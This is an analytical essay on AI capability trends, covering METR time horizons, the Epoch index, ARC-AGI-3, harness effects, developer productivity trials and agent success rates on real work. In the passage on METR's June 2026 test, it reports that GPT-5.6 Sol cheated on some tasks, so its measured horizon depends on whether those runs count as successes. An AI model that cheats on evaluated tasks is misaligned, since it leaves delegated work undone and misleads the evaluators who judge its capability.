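METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps the fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. This makes little difference to the long trend, but figures from before and after March aren't strictly comparable.

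The first five rows below come from the January release. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which gave it two days after the correction. The Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released or announced | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
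| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | after |

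The horizon doubled about every 5.6 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then about every 3.7 months up to Claude Opus 4.5. Progress sped up, but without an obvious leap in the series. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025 if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Companies did scale it up, but METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

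### Why the start date matters

METR's January release contains several doubling times, depending on which models go into the fit:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in a year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR's trend supports very different forecasts depending on the starting year. If an agent can do one-week tasks now, extrapolating from the trend since 2019 suggests it will do tasks of between three and four weeks in a year, while extrapolating from the trend since 2024 suggests 17 weeks.

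The long fit averages over what look like two different periods, so the short fit describes the recent one better, but it is based on fewer models. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for its 89-day estimate of the doubling time since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. The main thing METR changed between the two columns of doubling times was the set of tasks. On the new tasks, the estimate for the first GPT-4 fell by 35%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper and cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR considers the new suite better overall, but thinks its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A 20% difference between published doubling times is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in the pace of AI progress.

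The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

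Leading models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so the trend line's start date matters. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at about 40 minutes. A line that starts in 2024 includes that climb, so part of its steepness may come from the scale. Agents' horizons are already far above 30 minutes, so the easy stretch won't add to their measured gains in 2027.

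Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. METR's newest figure, from November, is 3.6 months. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the current doubling time.

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January release, put that pace at about ten-fold a year, up from roughly three-fold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning is that a company can quickly multiply a small item in its budget. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power, raising it to 10% is a ten-fold increase that hardly affects the rest. At 50% it can at most double, and after that it can only grow as fast as the whole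 budget.

There was little sign of this slowdown by November 2026, but one would have been hard to predict from the trend line. METR doesn't fit its data to an S-curve, which would level off, because the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. The time-horizon record is therefore poor evidence about when the rate of improvement will change, though it is good evidence about the current rate.

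### Why METR ran out of tasks

Even after the January update, METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed on five of those, and the times for the rest were estimates. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding long tasks to the test suite makes time-horizon estimates more precise. When METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks later and solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show clearly where its success rate falls off.

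The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. At the bottom of the range, the model would be no improvement on Claude Opus 4.5, and at the top it would be a year ahead of the trend. David Rein, a METR researcher whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee thought that the high estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a large part of why progress seemed to accelerate in early 2026, and that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally either, but she still concluded that her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

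Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how METR scored the runs in which it judged that the agent had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under a third treatment.

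The same model's result rises from 11.3 to 270 hours if cheated tasks count as successes. That difference is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the current pace. No scoring rule is clearly right. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because an agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, but the 270-hour figure includes work the agent never did. The lower figure seems more relevant to someone who wants to delegate work, because a cheated task is still not done.

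### METR's November 2026 update

METR addressed part of this problem on 20 November 2026 by publishing results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. The main result, according to The Information's account as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

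If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 11-fold in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.7 months. This is very close to the post-2024 trend, so extending that trend would have predicted the growth roughly correctly. The comparison is rough because it uses two suites and a rounded figure.

AI models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

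Given Marcus's argument, we should expect this split. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and software can't score work like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. METR's horizon tasks are mostly checkable, so they are the kind of work agents do best. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agents' success rate at only 46% on tasks of two to four hours that the company's researchers actually give them.

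The new judgment tasks have only one round of results, so nobody can yet say how fast agents are improving at them. Judgment won't necessarily improve slowly, since METR earlier found broadly similar growth rates across nine benchmarks in other fields, including science, robotics and driving, despite very different starting levels.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a useful check because it can keep rising after one of its benchmarks hits a ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

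Epoch AI dates an acceleration to April 2024. The best score on the index then rose about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. The rate has been fairly steady since. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a later Epoch AI estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of the index that OpenAI runs internally. The OpenAI figure is slightly higher, but it covers a different period and a different version of the index, so it is weak evidence of further acceleration.

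These rates fit METR's. Using the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon:

| ECI points a year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| 8 (before April 2024) | 7.5 months |
| 14 | 4.3 months |
| 15 | 4 months |
| 16.4 | 3.7 months |

For the older models, this agreement is only weak evidence for the rule, because the rule came from comparing those same models' ECI scores and horizons. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test. It scored 17 ECI points more than GPT-5, so the rule predicts a horizon 3.4 doublings longer. By METR's figures, the difference is about 3.5 doublings.

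The index is also evidence against part of Fithian's objection. It is built from many other benchmarks, and its growth sped up at about the same time as METR's measure. An easy stretch in METR's task lengths would not explain that, so most of the 2024 acceleration is probably real. Growth sped up only once, and public models have stayed close to the new trend line since.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview leave the trend?

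Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for an exception. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and many people took it as the start of another acceleration.

That spring, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. By the jump test, that is a jump of four months, or three if the elapsed time is measured to a full release a month later.

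Mythos Preview was not a jump on Epoch AI's scale. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to that scale, plotted them beside models from OpenAI and Google, and got about 161 for Mythos Preview. A trend of 15 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 reaches 160 in April 2026, so Mythos Preview was about one point, or less than a month, ahead of the trend. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

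Todd first thought that Anthropic's index included more programming benchmarks and Epoch AI's more mathematics. A reader of his post pointed out that both charts used the same scores from Anthropic, so the disagreement was over which models to compare Mythos Preview with. It was well above the trend for Anthropic's own earlier models and roughly on the trend for the best models from any company, which could happen if Anthropic had been behind and caught up.

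The trend line across all companies is the right one for forecasting what the best agents will be able to do, and not much happened on that line in April 2026. Anthropic's own trend line matters more for judging whether research inside Anthropic had sped up.

METR's time horizons are too uncertain to settle the dispute. If Mythos Preview raised the horizon at 50% success from 12 hours to 16, it was exactly on trend, since that increase is 0.4 of a doubling and takes 1.7 months at the current pace. But 16 hours was only a lower bound. If the true figure was 55 hours, the top of the interval, the jump was nearly seven months.

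Todd suggested watching the 80% horizon, which is less affected by the shortage of long tasks. From Anthropic's index, he expected about six hours for Mythos Preview. Naam gives METR's figure as four hours, which is still two doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about one hour. Two doublings normally take eight months and these took two, so this measure shows a jump of about six months ahead of the trend. Both horizons are rounded, and if the ratio between them is off by a factor of two, the jump could be anywhere from two months to ten. Even so, this is the best evidence on METR's scale that Mythos Preview was unusual.

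If there was a jump, its cause matters for 2027. Todd considered four explanations:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.
- Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power for training. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger.
- The model had learned general skills such as planning and correcting errors, which would let horizons grow ever faster.
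- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He found the first two most plausible. A larger training run brings future progress forward, but a company can't raise its spending that steeply every few months. Claude Opus 4.7, the next model on Anthropic's chart, fits this explanation. It came from the smaller Opus line, was announced nine days after Mythos Preview, and was back on the old trend.

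The third explanation, which would have the largest consequences, is that an agent that can plan and correct itself over several weeks should also manage several months, since it needs the same skills. The reader who corrected Todd's account of the two indices doubted this. A junior programmer who can deliver a large feature with little supervision isn't necessarily ready to lead a project of a million lines of code over several years. Longer projects require different skills, such as deciding how the parts should fit together. METR's new judgment tasks support this doubt, because agents find them hard for reasons other than length.

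An acceleration should have continued in the months since then, but GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, six points more than the estimate for Mythos Preview five months earlier. That is about 14 points a year, the same rate as before. The time horizons are consistent with this. Todd had guessed from Anthropic's index that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was around 40 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's was about the same on METR's new suite five months later. Either Mythos Preview's horizon was well short of 40 hours, the best horizon barely grew over the summer, or the two suites aren't comparable. None of these suggests a faster trend among released models.

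In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then continued at its earlier rate. He argues that Anthropic's internal models, which METR studied in the autumn, rule this out for Anthropic.

### An apparent leap on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on single benchmarks can rise far more abruptly than METR's horizon or the ECI. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, another model had passed 60%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

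| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 0.52 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | 6.91 |

The score's apparent acceleration over the summer is mostly an effect of measuring progress in percentages. The score rose by 30 percentage points in the four months to July, then by 33 points in six weeks. In log-odds, those gains were 4.45 and 1.36, or roughly one unit a month in both periods.

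Much of the climb would also have been easy to miss, because the score halfway between March's and July's, measured in log-odds, is only about 4%.

The log-odds scale doesn't fully explain the gain on ARC-AGI-3, which was 5.8 units on the standard harness from March to September. On the original ARC-AGI test, a gain of that size takes about 28 ECI points, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. The best ECI score would normally rise seven or eight points in six months. ARC-AGI-3 may be a much steeper test, on which a small general improvement makes a big difference. Or companies may have worked on the skills it requires, as they tend to do once a test becomes famous. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and neither requires a jump in general ability.

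Log-odds have a weakness too, because they magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. The gap between 99.5% and 99.9% is 1.6 units, more than GPT-6 Astra gained over Claude Opus 5, but on a small test it could result from just a few moves. The first and last rows of the table are therefore less precise than their decimals suggest.

### How much depends on the harness

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores came from the same model on the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. It got the higher one with a harness that had features OpenAI designed for managing context, the text a model receives at each step. An agent exploring an unfamiliar game accumulates a long record of moves and results. If the harness drops or garbles a rule the agent worked out earlier, the agent has to work it out again. Better context management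 can therefore turn failure into success without any change to the model.

Changing the harness added 6.4 units in log-odds, more than the whole rise from March to September on the standard one. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which is the right choice for measuring a trend because otherwise a software change would look like a more capable model. The 99.9% is still a real result, because people use agents with harnesses and a company can give customers the better harness straight away. A new harness can therefore raise a benchmark score overnight without any change to the underlying model.

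Such a large effect is unusual. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and the like. Researchers ran the same models in five harnesses. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Its odds of success were about twice as high in Pi, a difference of 0.7 in log-odds. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones. It also changed the ranking of some models, with GPT-6 Astra doing better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but worse in Claude Code.

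METR's time horizons have so far been less sensitive to the harness. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the one for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. GPT-4o's change was proportionally larger, at about 0.6 of a doubling, or two and a half months of progress at the current rate. ARC-AGI-3 may be a special case because so much of the task is remembering earlier moves. But agents working for a week also have to keep track of their earlier work, so harnesses could well matter more on METR's longer tasks than they did on its short ones.

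## Experiments that test agents on realistic work

Most of the benchmarks behind these trend lines use software to score results against criteria written in advance. In ordinary work, the instructions are often vague, the project has its own conventions, and a person decides whether the result is good enough. Agents tested under those conditions usually do much worse than the benchmarks suggest. A forecast for December 2027 depends mostly on how fast they are improving under those conditions, which few of the experiments can measure.

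### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Early experiments made AI look very helpful to programmers. In one, programmers with AI were 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran on real work. METR paid $150 an hour to 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average.

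Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a task into more pieces.

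Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The trial measured how much AI helps maintainers who know their code extremely well, not what agents can do alone. Maintainers are so much faster than contractors that an assistant as good as a contractor may not help them. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one.

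The trial is good evidence of how AI affected one group of programmers in early 2025, but it measured the effect only once, so it can't show the rate of improvement. The programmers' mistaken belief that they were faster may stay relevant longer than the measured effect. It is a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains, including the four-fold gain from Anthropic's staff.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

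METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published estimates for two groups, which are shown here below the original result:

| Programmers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
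| 47 new recruits in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial alone doesn't establish that AI saved any time, because both of the newer intervals include zero. Taken at face value, though, the estimates suggest that AI went from slowing the returning programmers down to speeding them up within about a year.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because the trial required people to do half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many no longer wanted to. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

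Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Doing all ten with AI takes 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the programmer leaves the two tasks where AI helps most out of a trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

Programmers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped people up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes more confidently that newer models probably speed programmers up materially. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analyses the data with assumptions that deliberately favour large speed-ups, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%.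 That figure isn't meant as a best guess, but it suggests that selection would have to be severe to hide a doubling of productivity.

This problem will get worse as AI improves, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to give it up. A third trial of the same design in 2027 could therefore miss a large change.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent solves one if its code passes the automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed the tests. They decided whether they would merge each change into the project, without being told who or what had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the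 projects had accepted years before.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR scored the models relative to that 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

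An earlier METR study compared test results with reviews by METR staff on 18 much harder tasks. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 lines, and those in the newer study about 17, so the newer study is weak evidence about large features.

METR also calculated what each way of judging would mean for the 50% time horizon:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
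|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was roughly seven times longer when measured by whether its code passed tests than by whether maintainers would accept it. If both horizons double every four months, agents would write code that maintainers accept about 11 months after they write code of the same difficulty that passes tests. With that delay, a forecaster should expect less capable agents in December 2027 but the same rate of improvement.

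It is unclear whether the two horizons grow at the same pace. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

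The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems with quality and conventions, so part of the gap could close quickly. If a harness made agents check their work against the project's conventions, maintainers might see a sudden improvement even with the same model.

### Freelance projects

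In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on whole projects instead of small fixes. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. They left out work that requires talking to a client or working in a team. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

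An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and a half-finished project counts as a failure.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, out of a total of $144,000 for all the projects, so the six were cheaper than average. Many of the failures were basic. Agents delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, files that wouldn't open, and images of a house that looked different from one image to the next.

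Scores have since risen sharply. The July figure below comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article about the 10 November leaderboard.

| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | −3.66 |
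| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| November 2026, second place | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | −1.31 |
| November 2026, first place | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety describes this as a doubling every three months. That rate fits the first year but can't continue past March 2027, when the score would pass 100%.

Log-odds are a better guide. They rose by roughly 0.25 a month up to July and 0.33 a month after that. At the earlier pace, the best score in November would have been about a third, so Claude Fable 5.2 was only one or two months ahead of the trend. Without that model, the best score would have been 21.3% and the pace since July just 0.09 a month, so the index would have slowed down in the autumn instead of speeding up.

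The agents also got more resources over the year. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. It had also added a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. No model has published scores under both arrangements, so we can't tell how much of the rise up to July came from better models.

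The source of the improvement matters for forecasting, because developers can gain from adding a critic only once, and they can't triple the budget every year without agents becoming more expensive than freelancers.

The index also shows limits to applying METR's time horizons outside software. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate horizons from the index's results and found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that agents can do half of all week-long freelance projects.

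### When software judges the work

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated one, an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It adjusted this judge until it agreed with people about the average score of four older models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Models | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
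| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated the rate of progress as well as the level. From the older models to Claude Opus 4.8, the log-odds rose by about 1.0 according to people and 2.0 according to the automated judge.

In one project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and agents are still bad at using such programs. The automated judge ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it is useful for comparing them, but not for measuring how much they have improved.

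Human judgments have weaknesses too. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time by rejecting nearly everything. Better evidence is that evaluators gave opposite answers only 5.9% of the time when they compared two agents' work head to head. Agreement about acceptance will matter more now that agents pass 41% of projects, because there are probably more borderline cases.

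### Partly finished and fully finished work

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against a list of requirements. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

This measures partial completion, so an average of 65% could mean that an agent finishes about two thirds of the tasks and fails the rest, or that it gets about two thirds of the way through every task and finishes none. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time.

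In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a stricter test of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. So Claude Fable 5.2 can satisfy a freelancer's client on 41% of projects and still fall short of what an employer wants. The two results don't show how fast agents are improving, because they concern different work and are only a month apart.

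When the Remote Labor Index launched, its best score was 2.5%, but Mazeika and colleagues noted that models were already close to human performance on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval's tasks include writing and searching the web, which many professions share, whereas the index uses whole projects.

The newest GDPval results didn't all improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of the test. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 45-point gap means the older model would win about 56% of them. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have lost points by stopping too early. A model can therefore set a record on a general index and still do slightly worse at office work than an older one. Elo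 ratings measure only relative quality, so they don't show whether either model's work was good enough to use.

The broadest evidence on whether AI improves suddenly is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 tasks. They looked for "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks while its performance on others stays the same. They found little sign of these, and mostly saw continuous improvement across many tasks at once. This is fairly good evidence for gradual change, but the study only included text-based tasks that language models can attempt, so it would have missed a sudden gain at making 3D models or operating professional software.

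### Why a repeated test is more useful for forecasting

The programmers in METR's first trial used tools from February to June 2025. By December 2027, those tools will be about two and a half years old. If horizons double every four months, they will have doubled more than seven times by then, growing over a hundredfold. Even a perfect measurement from 2025 couldn't show how much time that growth would save.

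Repeating a trial helps only if the two results are comparable. METR's second trial had different pay, mostly different people and a different selection of tasks, so the change in its estimates reflects these differences as well as the change in AI. METR is considering new designs, such as paying more for shorter and more intensive experiments, assigning each person to work with or without AI throughout, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would be less realistic, but they would suit forecasting best, because METR could run them again every year.

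The Remote Labor Index already works this way. The projects and the standard for accepting them have stayed the same, so a rise in the score means agents can complete projects they used to fail. If the log-odds of the best score keep rising at the past year's average pace, that score will be about 96% in December 2027. Without Claude Fable 5.2, the projection starts from the second-place score and reaches about 76%. The trend also depends on a small number of projects at launch. If three more had passed, the first score would have been 3.8%, and the year's gain in log-odds would have been 0.4 smaller.

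Both forecasts assume that the remaining projects are harder versions of those agents already complete. If a quarter of them need something agents still can't do, such as playtesting a real-time game, progress could stall at around 85% however quickly agents improve at everything else. Even a score near 100% wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review the index, GDPval and a third benchmark. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that agents can do a whole job, because much of a real job is finding out what the client needs.

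## How often agents finish real research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies can study how agents perform on real work by recording what happens when their own researchers delegate tasks to agents. OpenAI has published such records for most of 2026, so they show change over time, which few experiments do. But the researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI uses its own software to judge whether the agent succeeded.

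### How OpenAI counts a success

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published the rates at which coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them from January to July. It used another AI agent, an "agentic classifier", to judge whether they had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them.

A researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run crashed. If the agent's fix gets the run going again, the classifier has evidence of the outcome. If the researcher closes the session without trying the fix, the outcome is uncertain, and OpenAI excludes the task. It also excludes data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

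In September OpenAI counted a task as a success even if the researcher had stepped in, and it reported these interventions separately. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The headline figures in its second report, on 18 November, count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that OpenAI used an updated methodology for them. Combining the two reports into one series could therefore show a drop in the autumn that never happened. The November report has its own figures for March, which are the right ones to compare with October's.

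### Success by length and by kind of work

The share of tasks that agents finished on their own rose a great deal between March and October, according to OpenAI:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

These averages combine kinds of work with very different rates. The rates below cover 1 August to 18 October. The second and fourth come from iXBT, and the others from OpenAI's summary of its report.

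| Task | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

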